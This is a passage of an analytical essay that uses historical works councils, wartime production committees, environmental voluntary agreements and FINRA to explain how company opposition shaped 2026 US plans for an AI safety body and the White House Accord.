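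A government could offer legal protection instead of money. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose letting the people an AI agent affects decide whether it gets the computing power to run, by contributing to a fund for or against it. They concede that a commercial platform may not adopt a scheme that lets outsiders halt its product. One of their remedies is to cap the company's liability as long as it stays within the limits these people have authorised. The cap works like a side payment, except that victims bear any losses above it. The scheme also excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, which is much of what a body for frontier developers would address.

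The other remedy is a binding promise about the division. If both sides could permanently fix the weaker side's share at 25 per cent, both would want full power. The stronger side would then get 105 and the weaker side 35, each more than it gets at x = 0.20. Freeman and Lazear consider having the state fix the shares but think it unlikely to work, because the division depends on what each side can threaten to do, and a stronger council can threaten more. They heard of German councils that traded their legal say over the timing of holidays for wages or benefits above the industry agreement. An industry-wide agreement on pay at least limits such trades, which may be why councils exist mainly in countries where unions and employers' federations bargain centrally.

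The Baltimore and Ohio Railroad managed a partial separation of this kind in the 1920s. *Industrial democracy* (Guzda, 1984) describes how its joint committees of managers and union members dealt with methods and product quality but avoided issues traditionally left to collective bargaining. In return, the company promised steady employment and a share of the gains. *Labor-Management Cooperation* (Siegel and Weinberg, 1982) reports that workers made more than 18,000 suggestions in the first five years and that 83 per cent were approved. The committees stayed active until the 1940s.

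Many other American employers set up councils in the same decade. At their peak, these covered about 10 per cent of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and public utilities, but most did not last. Freeman and Lazear report that when business worsened, many firms took back the limited powers they had granted and cut wages and jobs without consulting anyone. An employer's promise to cooperate is less reliable once the employer expects the relationship to end soon, and workers who foresee this have reason to withhold their best information. A contract enforceable in court would help, but it is hard to write one that covers every way of using or undermining a council.

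### A good outside option is a veto

In the example, the stronger side gets 80 if there is no body. It would prefer x = 0.20, but it would accept anything up to about 0.42 rather than have no body. Where they settle in that range depends on which side can make the final offer. If the weaker side can, the joint gain rises to about 126.

Now suppose the stronger side finds a better alternative, worth 82. It will then accept no more than about 0.29. If the alternative is worth 83, it refuses every possible body, because even its favourite is worth only 82.4 to it. An improvement of 3 in the stronger side's alternative was enough to prevent the body from forming, even though the body itself has not changed and would still produce a large joint gain.

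A party with this much leverage rarely needs to refuse outright. It can offer to join if the body only gives advice, or if every decision requires its consent. The others may accept because a weak body is better for them than none. At x = 0.20, the weaker side gets 32, compared with 20 if there is no body. Company opposition could therefore change the American plans for an AI safety body in 2026 without any company rejecting the idea of one.

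The stronger side will also concede more if its outside option gets worse, which can happen because of a strike, a scandal, a draft law or a war. If the value of that option fell from 80 to 70, the stronger side would accept a body with power up to about 0.72. It will probably ask for its concessions back once the pressure has gone.

### Britain's Whitley councils

During the First World War, strikes repeatedly disrupted British munitions works, shipyards and railways. In a series of reports beginning in 1917, a government committee under J. H. Whitley, deputy speaker of the House of Commons, proposed that employers and workers form joint councils for each factory, district and industry. Guzda notes that the final report recommended equal standing for workers at every level. Because the scheme was voluntary, it is a fair test of what each side would accept.

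Ministers gave Parliament the following counts (Hansard 1919, 1921, 1927, 1930). The interim committees dealt with the problems of post-war reconstruction, and some later became councils.

| Date | Bodies |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 1919 | 19 councils |
| 1 April 1919 | 29 councils |
| May 1921 | 59 active councils and 10 suspended; 12 interim committees working and 8 suspended |
| March 1927 | 53 councils and interim committees in existence; 40 others had ceased to function |
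| December 1930 | 42 national councils in industry |

By the 1927 count, about four in seven of the bodies had survived several years of heavy unemployment, a better record than the scheme's reputation suggests. The 1930 figure leaves out any remaining interim committees, so it doesn't necessarily mean that eleven more bodies had closed.

The scheme had much less success with the most important industries. Coal mining, cotton, engineering and shipbuilding, which had strong unions and employers' associations, stayed out. A later list in Hansard includes silk, wallpaper, quarrying, tramways, and soap and candles. It also includes railway councils, but those were based on an Act of 1921, so they don't show what the railway companies would have chosen freely.

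Outside options explain the pattern fairly well. In a strongly organised industry, each side already had a way of getting what it wanted, which a council might have weakened. Freeman and Lazear point out that union leaders can also be the stronger party, since a council that represents workers well may take over some of the union's role. Complaints from the time also fit this explanation. Guzda quotes a British employer who thought the councils an expensive luxury that benefited only labour, and reports that the more militant unions opposed cooperation with employers on principle.

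But a simpler explanation for the big industries' absence is that they already had procedures for negotiating, so a council had little to add. In the model's terms, the joint gain may have been small, and they could have stayed out without fearing the loss of a larger share of it. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

In 1927 the minister gave a different explanation. He said that many of the failed councils had been in industries where neither side was organised well enough to make one work, and he also blamed abnormal economic conditions and conflicts between districts and sections. Together with the absence of coal and engineering, this suggests that voluntary councils did best where both sides were organised enough to send representatives but had not yet built an arrangement they preferred.

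The councils lasted best in public service. The Modern Records Centre's *Ministry of Health Departmental Whitley Council minutes* run from 1919 to 1968. The archive describes Whitley councils as able to discuss any question of pay and conditions and to take disputes to arbitration, which is more power than Freeman and Lazear's employer would give voluntarily. But the state was an unusual employer, because it had no profits for a council to reduce and could hardly urge councils on private firms while refusing them to its own staff. The minutes show only that one ministry's council kept meeting, though it probably would not have done so for half a century if it had been useless.

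### American production committees in wartime

The United States ran a larger experiment in the Second World War, and the dispute over the committees' power is better documented. Philip Murray, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a federation of unions), wanted councils that would give labour a part in running whole industries. Donald Nelson, who directed the government's War Production Board, knew employers would refuse. According to Guzda, Nelson called instead for voluntary committees in individual plants, and Murray accepted so that employers would not abandon the programme.

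Even this alarmed some of them. Charles Wilson, president of General Motors, announced, "There will be none of this equal voice bunk at GM." Ford, asked to cooperate, replied that it knew of no case in which labour had run factories as well as management had. In most plants workers had little say in decisions. The War Production Board's own *Production Guide for Labor-Management Committees*, a pamphlet meant to help the committees improve efficiency, described efficiency as a responsibility of management.

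The committees spread quickly. Time's *Workers Help Management* reported in 1942 that more than 800 plants with about 2 million workers had them, and the War Production Board's booklet *Labor-management committees* put the number of committees at 1,600 that same year. Siegel and Weinberg put the total for 1942 to 1945 at about 5,000, out of some 20,000 plants the government had asked by letter. No more than about 3,000 operated at any one time. The plants with committees employed 7 million people, about 40 per cent of the workforce the Board hoped to reach, so large plants must have been more willing to take part than small ones.

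These totals overstate what the committees did. Guzda reports the Board's estimate that about 2,000 existed only on paper and about 500 took an active part in production questions such as the quality of work and the care of tools. Siegel and Weinberg think perhaps 1,000 dealt with productivity and saving scarce materials. By either estimate, at least four in five committees did little directly about production, although some helped with morale, absenteeism or carpooling.

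Active committees could be very useful. At a Westinghouse plant in Springfield, Massachusetts, as much as 15 per cent of output had been wasted or scrapped. A quality committee with three members from each side, supported by smaller groups in the workshops, cut the waste by more than half.

Hundreds of committees told the War Production Board they meant to continue after the war. Siegel and Weinberg write that most of them "simply vanished" when it ended, but give no count of the survivors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Collective Bargaining Clauses* (1956) shows that some arrangements continued, since it devoted part of a bulletin to contract terms for production committees. At a national conference that President Truman called in 1945, the management members declared they could not agree to joint management of their companies.

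Freeman and Lazear's theory explains well why the committees were weak from the start. In *Labour-Management Co-operation in United States War Production* (1948), Riegelman found that managers often resisted wartime arrangements that might affect labour relations in the long run, partly because they were thinking about the post-war years. They worried about what a committee would let workers demand later, which corresponds to the workers' rising share in the model. The war had also put pressure on employers to cooperate, because refusing could look unpatriotic, but that pressure ended with the war.

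The theory is less convincing about why the committees disappeared. Employers had already kept most of them weak, and in the model a firm keeps a weak council if it profits from one. Other explanations may matter more. The committees had been formed to help win the war, and the war was over. The government had given them low priority and little money. Once wage and price controls ended, strikes spread across the country in 1946 and 1947, and the two sides had little goodwill left for joint committees. Union leaders did not fight hard to keep them, and many preferred to win gains through bargaining, where nobody could accuse them of being too friendly with management. Committees that had existed only on paper, or had only organised car sharing, were of no use in peacetime.

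The aftermath of the First World War gives the theory firmer support, because employers replaced one kind of council with another. Guzda reports that government boards had created more than 225 shop councils by the end of the war, most of them by order. Bethlehem Steel abolished the council at its main plant less than a month after the armistice, and one employer admitted that he would never have started his committee unless forced to. Yet in the 1920s many employers enthusiastically adopted representation plans modeled on one that John D. Rockefeller had introduced at his Colorado mines to give workers a voice without a union. Employers evidently did not object to committees as long as the committees could not help a union gain power.

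### How far the comparison with AI holds

Works councils and production committees brought together people who also bargained with each other over pay, whereas an outside evaluator who reads a developer's incident reports gains no claim on its revenue. The weaker side's share may therefore rise much less with its power than in Freeman and Lazear's model, and a developer may accept more inspection than an employer would. The access that METR has won at Anthropic is some evidence for this. But the difference shrinks as the body's powers grow. An official who can delay a release can ask for concessions on other matters before letting it proceed, and a rival with a seat on the committee can learn things worth a great deal of money.

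In another respect, the model is too optimistic about AI. A council's gains go mostly to the firm and its workers, who both take part in the bargaining, while most victims of an AI disaster would have no part in it. Even developers and officials who bargained perfectly, with side payments and promises that everyone kept, would choose too weak a body if they counted only the benefits to themselves.

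The gains are also harder to see. Westinghouse could measure its scrap before and after the committee began work, but a body that slightly lowers the chance of a rare disaster may have nothing to measure for years. A developer that thinks the danger is small will expect little joint gain from giving the body more power, so it might refuse even if its own share of that gain were guaranteed.

In factories, the employer was usually the stronger party. With AI, it may be either the developer or the government, and the balance between them can shift. A developer whose models bring in more money each year can demand a weaker body each time the agreement is renewed. While the developer still needs the body's approval, it will probably agree to stronger powers than it would accept later, but those powers will last only if the developer can't withdraw them.

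## How company opposition reshaped the plans for a United States AI safety body in 2026

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a safety body that would test the most powerful AI models and report to a federal regulator. By December, six companies had instead signed a one-page accord and agreed to hire their own auditors. Three of the executives who signed it had reportedly urged Trump to drop the earlier plan. One of them, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly also had the idea for the accord. Many of these accounts come from anonymous sources, so the order of events is much clearer than the reasons for them.

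### The order Trump withdrew in May

The administration had already dropped one plan that spring. Officials had drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity because they were alarmed that attackers could use Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked draft that would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch. Developers could have declined, and one clause ruled out using the order to create compulsory licensing. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, about an hour beforehand, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

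Accounts conflict over who changed Trump's mind. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order* cites a Washington Post report that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all called the president. Musk said this was false, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision. Other reports named only Sacks. In June, Trump signed a slimmed-down version of the order that set up voluntary examination of models before release.

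Officials had thought Sacks supported the May order until the night before the signing, when he began to worry that the voluntary review could one day become mandatory. The same worry can arise about any voluntary body. A company that expects its promises to become legal requirements may refuse duties it would accept if they were sure to stay voluntary.

### Hassabis's plan for a supervised body

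In June, with no agreed system in place, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, by Eastland and Cook, reports that both companies thought the government had gone too far. Since staying outside a safety body no longer let them release whatever they liked, a body with known rules could leave them better off even if its tests slowed them down.

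On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a United States AI safety body. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was "probably only a few short years away". Under his plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Axios reported that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, and that Hassabis wanted it working before the end of the year.

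The leading developers would pay for the body, but independent experts would hold a majority on its board. Industry, government and developers of open models (models that anyone can download and run) would have the other seats. The rules would cover every frontier model, open or closed, from any country.

Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI* that many executives praised the plan, including the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI. Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall", and even Sacks said it had merit and was better than direct government regulation. But the praise came with no commitments, and nobody had yet chosen the people who would run the body.

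Others thought the plan was too weak. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits and a precise roadmap from voluntary to mandatory testing. Kahn also describes complaints about FINRA, the brokers' organisation that Hassabis took as his model. FINRA labelled no brokerages as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to give high-risk firms that label. A consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, and so is not neutral, counted at least 13 that deserved it. FINRA was accused of leniency even though it can fine and expel its members, so an AI body with the same powers might be just as lenient.

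*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) focuses on outsiders' access to AI models. Developers currently let outsiders test their models one release at a time, at the developers' discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. The article proposes that each company commit money and model access together for several years, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. Only neutral money would pay for deciding what counts as "safe", while industry would pay for shared testing tools. These terms would have made the body harder to weaken later, but a reluctant company would have found them harder to accept at the start.

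### How the draft order stalled

On 17 July Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that supervises FINRA. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* then described a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, citing two people who had seen a draft. By 28 August, progress had reportedly stalled (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

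*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, offered an explanation in mid-September. It cites "people familiar with the matter" who said that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had each spoken against the plan to Trump. Trump then did not agree to set up the body.

The evidence of opposition is weakest for Musk. He had publicly praised Hassabis's framework in July and flatly denied the similar story about May. The Information's account, as 李 relays it, attributes the stall to opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang and does not mention him. Musk might still have opposed the plan if he liked the framework but distrusted the people likely to run it. Zuckerberg and Huang both argued publicly in September against new rules or a joint slowdown, which makes it more plausible that they had opposed the plan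 in private but doesn't prove that they caused it to stall.

Trump might have refused anyway. In May he had worried about losing ground to China, and on 14 September he said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Some of his officials were also suspicious, including Vice President JD Vance, who said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Stan attributes the stall more generally to a lack of support inside the administration.

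Direct access to the president mattered, however. According to the Journal's sources, administration officials told AI executives that it was hard to build agreement when chief executives contacted Trump directly. An executive who could do that had something close to a veto without a seat on the proposed body. Political donations do not explain who won. Nvidia's Huang gave money towards Trump's White House ballroom, but Greg Brockman, a top OpenAI executive, and his wife gave $25 million, and OpenAI's side lost.

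### The objectors' case and the replies

The three executives reportedly complained that the body would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and worried about who would be chosen to run it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, publicly made a similar argument on 13 September. The Straits Times reports that he accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez said that AI needed guardrails and that the dispute was about who wrote them. Cohere signed the Paris call two months later, which suggests that his support for guardrails was sincere.

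Hassabis's design partly addressed this with an independent majority and seats for open-model developers. But Nguyen and colleagues note that even where public members outnumber industry representatives, as on FINRA's board, shifting conflicts of interest can pull the board away from public priorities. Expertise in testing frontier models is also concentrated in private companies, so an independent board might rely on the leading laboratories to tell it which tests were worth running.

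Compulsory testing before release could hold back small developers of open models, who publish their models freely and earn little from them. Hassabis's plan would have spared most of them, since the rules applied only above a capability threshold and the leading companies would pay for the body. But a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models might contain dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. If he is right, exempting open models would leave out some of the releases that most need testing. The rules would mostly burden competitors of the companies that helped write them if the danger turns out to be smaller than he fears.

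Zuckerberg also argued that a joint body was unnecessary. NDTV Profit quotes his view that every laboratory has the "responsibility and incentive" to develop its models safely and can do so alone. He wrote that Meta had slowed work on its Muse model without first asking its rivals to slow down. The argument makes sense where a danger comes from a company's own product and would mainly hurt its own business. It is less convincing where other people bear most of the harm, or where a company that pauses expects to lose its position. In February, Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause because it expected to lose its position if it paused.

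Huang's disagreement was more basic, and no change to the board would have resolved it. He said that the industry could have both speed and safety, that no new laws were needed, and that the prediction that AI could destroy humanity was "not grounded on science".

The objectors had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Sacks's investment firm holds stakes in Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit by blocking regulation. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from rules they helped write, so self-interest alone doesn't show which side was right.

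### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three leading companies began planning a standards body without waiting for the order. Their working group had been meeting since July, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). By 14 September Altman was saying that the main American laboratories would have to set up such a body even if the government did not support it. OpenAI confirmed the joint work the next day, and on 24 September The Information reported the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

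李 reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. This gave them a reason to go ahead without the objectors, but it also meant that industry disagreement could delay further government involvement indefinitely.

The planners want the Authority to set standards for incident reports and auditors, support outside testing before release, and spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre, CAISI. The mix of names suggests that the planners want to be credible with both political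 parties and with safety researchers. The list is tentative, because nobody had formally approached some of the candidates.

Whether the Authority should run its own tests depends partly on CAISI, which has been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that CAISI was believed to have lost influence as agencies fought over who should lead on AI. Some of the Authority's planners want it to run tests in addition to CAISI's, but they have not settled how the two would divide the work.

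The first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or many open-model developers, though the standards could later cover their models if those became capable enough. The objectors had complained that a supervised body would give too much power to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those three companies were now planning a body without a federal supervisor, and nobody had reported that it would keep the independent majority Hassabis had proposed. In that respect, the objectors' complaint applied more strongly to the new plan than to the draft order they had stopped. But the Authority will have no legal power to keep a rival's model off the market, and that power may have been what worried the objectors most.

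A news aggregator said in early October that the Authority had launched ahead of schedule, but no reliable report had confirmed this by 4 December.

### The White House Accord

While the three companies planned their Authority, Zuckerberg was reportedly working on what became the Accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source familiar with the matter who said Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. The account seems to rest on this one person. Zuckerberg publicly called the Accord "a significant positive step", which fits the account but is weak support for it, because most of the other signatories could have praised it too.

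On 29 September Trump and the leaders of the six companies signed the document. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company undertakes to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't hack into systems;
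- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- assign an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive the reports.

The companies also acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The opening principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is very close to what Zuckerberg had argued earlier that month. His view of who should control safety prevailed, though the wording doesn't show that he wrote the principle.

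According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore report clean audits after very different examinations. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that several guests at the White House that day did not sign. They included the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD, executives from the software company Palantir, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Microsoft's absence from the signatories is surprising because its chief executive had praised Hassabis's more demanding plan. The White House may simply not have asked him to sign.

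### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

Trump also said at the signing that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Early in October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Jay Clayton leads. The Accord had not given the signatories a group of officials to deal with. The task force did, though it had no announced power to enforce the Accord.

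On 3 December members of the task force met the six signatories and set deadlines of 31 December for internal teams and auditors and 31 January 2027 for the rest. SpaceX now represents Musk's AI business among the signatories. CNA reports that the companies will also announce by 31 December how they plan to introduce their controls. The deadlines are voluntary, like the Accord, but they make it easier to notice when a company has done nothing, because on 1 January anyone can ask it who its auditor is.

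It will be harder to tell whether the controls cover enough. The companies have promised to monitor their models in "critical areas", but 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays Semafor's reporting, says these areas have not been fully defined yet. An auditor can check whether controls work as intended only after someone has decided what they are for. If each company makes that decision for itself, a firm worried about what an audit might find can define its critical areas narrowly and still meet every deadline.

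### What survived from July to December

The table compares Hassabis's proposal with the three plans that followed. The public accounts describe the draft order only in outline.

| | Hassabis's proposal | Draft executive order | Standards Authority | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Developers of any frontier model, open or closed | Developers of state-of-the-art models | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; membership rules undecided | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
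| Government role | Oversight and seats on the board | Public-private body; a related Treasury plan had it report to the Securities and Exchange Commission | None | President signed; officials discuss progress with companies |
| Testing | Up to 30 days before release; voluntary, then compulsory | Supervision of model releases; details not public | Support for outside tests; planners disagree about running their own | Each company monitors its own models; no common method |
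| Audit | Not a main feature; Bengio asked for it | Not reported | Standards for qualifying auditors | Each company hires an outside auditor |
| Sanction | Eventually, no US release without passing | Not reported | Not decided | None |
| Workers' place | No seat | Not reported | None reported | No seat |
| Source | Axios; Kahn | The Information; Hess; Eastland and Cook | 李; Stan | The Western Journal; Business Standard; CNA |

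Hassabis proposed a common body that would test every company's models and could eventually keep a model that failed off the American market. The Accord has no equivalent of either power. It does include outside audits, which Bengio had found missing from Hassabis's plan, and it brought in Meta, Nvidia and xAI. None of the plans is known to give employees a vote, although many of the warnings that autumn came from people who had worked at these companies.

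### Dilution, compromise or advantage

The reluctant companies may have diluted the plan. This fits the result well, since the parts that disappeared would have let someone other than the developer stop a release. It also fits the bargaining model, in which a party content with no safety body will offer a weak one. But nobody seems to have cut the stronger clauses from the draft order. The order stalled, and a different document appeared about a month later. The draft may also have been weaker than Hassabis's proposal, in which case the reluctant companies removed less than it appears from the table.

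A more charitable explanation is that the Accord was the most that all six companies and the president would accept. Trump opposed regulation, and the companies, all rivals, signed within about a week of Zuckerberg's reported idea. But some of them were plainly willing to do more. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and were planning common standards with Google. What everyone could agree on therefore depended heavily on the companies that wanted least, which makes this explanation hard to distinguish from dilution.

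AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* offers a third explanation, that the signatories were protecting themselves from competition. The blog points out that the Accord is 308 words long and has no penalties, and argues that every frontier laboratory already had the safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight it describes. If Congress later turned the Accord into law, the signatories would already have written the rules, and smaller rivals would have to pay to set up these measures from scratch.

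The argument has some force because the Accord does mention future laws. But the blog also claims that the signatories accepted less than any of them had publicly demanded, which can't be true of Nvidia, whose chief executive had said that no new rules were needed. If every company already had all four layers of control, the companies would have had little reason to spend part of December setting dates for internal teams and auditors. Above all, the Accord doesn't yet restrict anyone's rivals, so a company that mainly wanted to shut out rivals should have preferred Hassabis's plan, which could eventually have barred untested models from the market.

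The best explanation for what the Accord leaves out seems to be that the reluctant companies weakened it, though the evidence for how they did so comes mostly from anonymous sources. The desire for an advantage over competitors may matter more for the Standards Authority, because three leading companies would define which models count as "frontier" and who may audit them. The signatories' position on a later law could make their motives clearer. If they ask Congress to impose the Accord's four layers on every developer, including small ones whose models pose little danger, AI Central's suspicion will look much stronger. It would count against that suspicion if they supported a law that exempted those small developers and subjected the signatories' own models to common tests.

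## How law and the threat of law bring companies in

A company that stays out of a voluntary body is still subject to any law passed later, so the prospect of a law affects how attractive staying out is. American developers had fairly little to fear from Congress in 2026. In September, senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the bill had little chance of becoming law, because Trump had suggested he wouldn't sign new rules. Because the threat of legislation was so weak, the White House Accord was unlikely to require much of developers.

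### Joining to avoid a mandate

Economists worked out how the threat of law affects companies by studying polluters. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a firm negotiating a voluntary agreement when both know that a legislature may impose a rule if the talks fail.

Suppose the mandate would cost the firm 100, a voluntary body would cost it 30, and joining would remove the threat. If p is the chance of a mandate when the firm stays out, refusing costs it 100p on average. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about the average, joins when

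100p ≥ 30,

that is, when it puts the chance of a mandate at 30 per cent or more. A firm that especially fears a large loss would join at a lower chance.

In practice, joining a safety body may reduce the threat of a law without removing it. Suppose complying with the law would cost a firm 100, joining the body costs 30, and the chance of the law passing is 50 per cent if the firm stays out and 25 per cent if it joins. Joining costs 55 on average (30 for the body and 25 for the remaining risk), while staying out costs 50, so the firm refuses. But if everything the firm does for the body also counts towards complying with the law, the law would cost it only another 70. Joining then costs 47.5 on average, so the firm joins. Founders can therefore attract members by choosing standards close to those a future law would probably require.

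When a mandate is unlikely, a firm will accept only weak terms for joining a voluntary body. If a mandate would cost the firm 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of becoming law, the firm will refuse to join any body that costs it more than 10. Officials can't easily insist on stricter terms, because if talks fail they have only a one-in-ten chance of getting a law.

In their working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) find that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that benefits both, but that the pollution cuts generally grow with the chance of legislation. If the chance is high enough, the agreement may achieve the best level for society. The law need not be certain, because voluntary measures can be cheaper than legally required ones. If a mandate would cost a firm 100, but the firm could provide the same protection for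 60 by choosing its own methods, a 60 per cent chance of the mandate would make that acceptable, though a firm in a strong bargaining position might still hold out for a weaker agreement.

With several firms, free riding becomes a problem again. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, consider a threat against a whole industry that fails to meet an environmental goal. A firm that expects the others to meet the goal can save the 30 it would have spent and still avoid the mandate. Officials could prevent this by threatening only the firms that stay out, but then the law has to treat members and outsiders differently.

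### Campaigners and lobbyists

In the model in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the threat of a law comes from consumers, who have to pay to organise before they can win it. Firms can discourage them by improving voluntarily first. Suppose a law would be worth 60 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 40. Voluntary measures worth 20 to them would be enough to prevent the campaign, because the law would then add only 40. If campaigning cost 55, measures worth 5 would be enough.

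The campaigners in this example end up no worse off than if they had fought and won, but people without a campaign may lose a great deal. The future victims of a rare AI disaster don't know who they are, which makes them hard to organise. A public scare makes campaigning easier. Reuters reports that alarm grew in September after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI's builders believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An industry that wants to prevent a law then has to offer more than it would have a year earlier.

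There is some evidence that firms respond in this way. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation and found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when membership rose. Conservation-minded people are also customers and neighbours, so the threat may not explain the whole effect. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* summarises research which found that voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. But governments may choose voluntary programmes because opponents have already blocked anything stronger, a possibility that Lyon (2000) explores in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. Some programmes may therefore have performed badly because there was no credible threat of regulation.

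Firms can also lobby to lower the chance of a law. The firm in the earlier example faces a 50 per cent chance of a law and could remove that threat by joining at a cost of 30. If spending 10 on lobbying would cut the chance to 15 per cent, staying out would cost 25 (10 for lobbying plus an expected 15 from the law), so the firm would prefer to lobby. Officials would have to reduce the cost of membership to 25 for it to join.

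Voluntary agreements can still be worthwhile when there is lobbying, because lobbying also weakens the law that would replace them. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, models a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby, and finds that a beneficial agreement regularly emerges and is more efficient than the legal limit. Glachant (2004) is less optimistic, partly because its model includes the fact that such agreements usually aren't legally binding. In that model, the agreement never reaches the best level for society, though it sometimes does better than the law.

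A company can try to change what a law says as well as whether it passes. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require the largest developers to test their models, report major incidents and admit outside evaluators. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that a disaster was both foreseeable and close. The expected harm would have to exceed either 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A bill like this may make a law more likely to pass while giving companies less reason to fear it. If a firm expected the law to cost it 40 instead of 100, it would join a voluntary body that cost 30 only if the law had at least a 75 per cent chance of passing, up from 30 per cent.

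A federal law might even lower compliance costs for some developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would require severe-risk plans, incident reports and independent review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to the sponsor's office, the bill was part of a package that would also replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A company that already has to follow several states' rules has less reason to join a voluntary body to avoid a single national law.

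### How FINRA gets its members

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google modelled their planned Standards Authority on FINRA, whose rules brokers can't escape by resigning. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began as a voluntary association. It registered in 1939 under the Maloney Act of 1938, which allowed brokers to form associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Members could refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a broker who stayed out had to trade at the prices the public paid.

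This was a stronger members-only benefit than any AI body now offers, yet some brokers stayed out. From the 1960s the SEC had to supervise those brokers directly. Congress ended that arrangement in 1983 by requiring brokers to join, with narrow exceptions such as firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to. FINRA took over from the older association in 2007. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, can change them, and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished.

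A voluntary AI safety body could copy the committees and most of the rules of a securities self-regulator. But a developer that disliked an audit could resign and keep selling its models, so the body would have to avoid offending the members it most needed. A small developer that thought a standard was unfair would have no agency to appeal to. The body would also lack protection from antitrust law. In two cases in 1975, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to certain restrictions on securities trading because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A private body that set common limits on AI releases would have no such supervisor.

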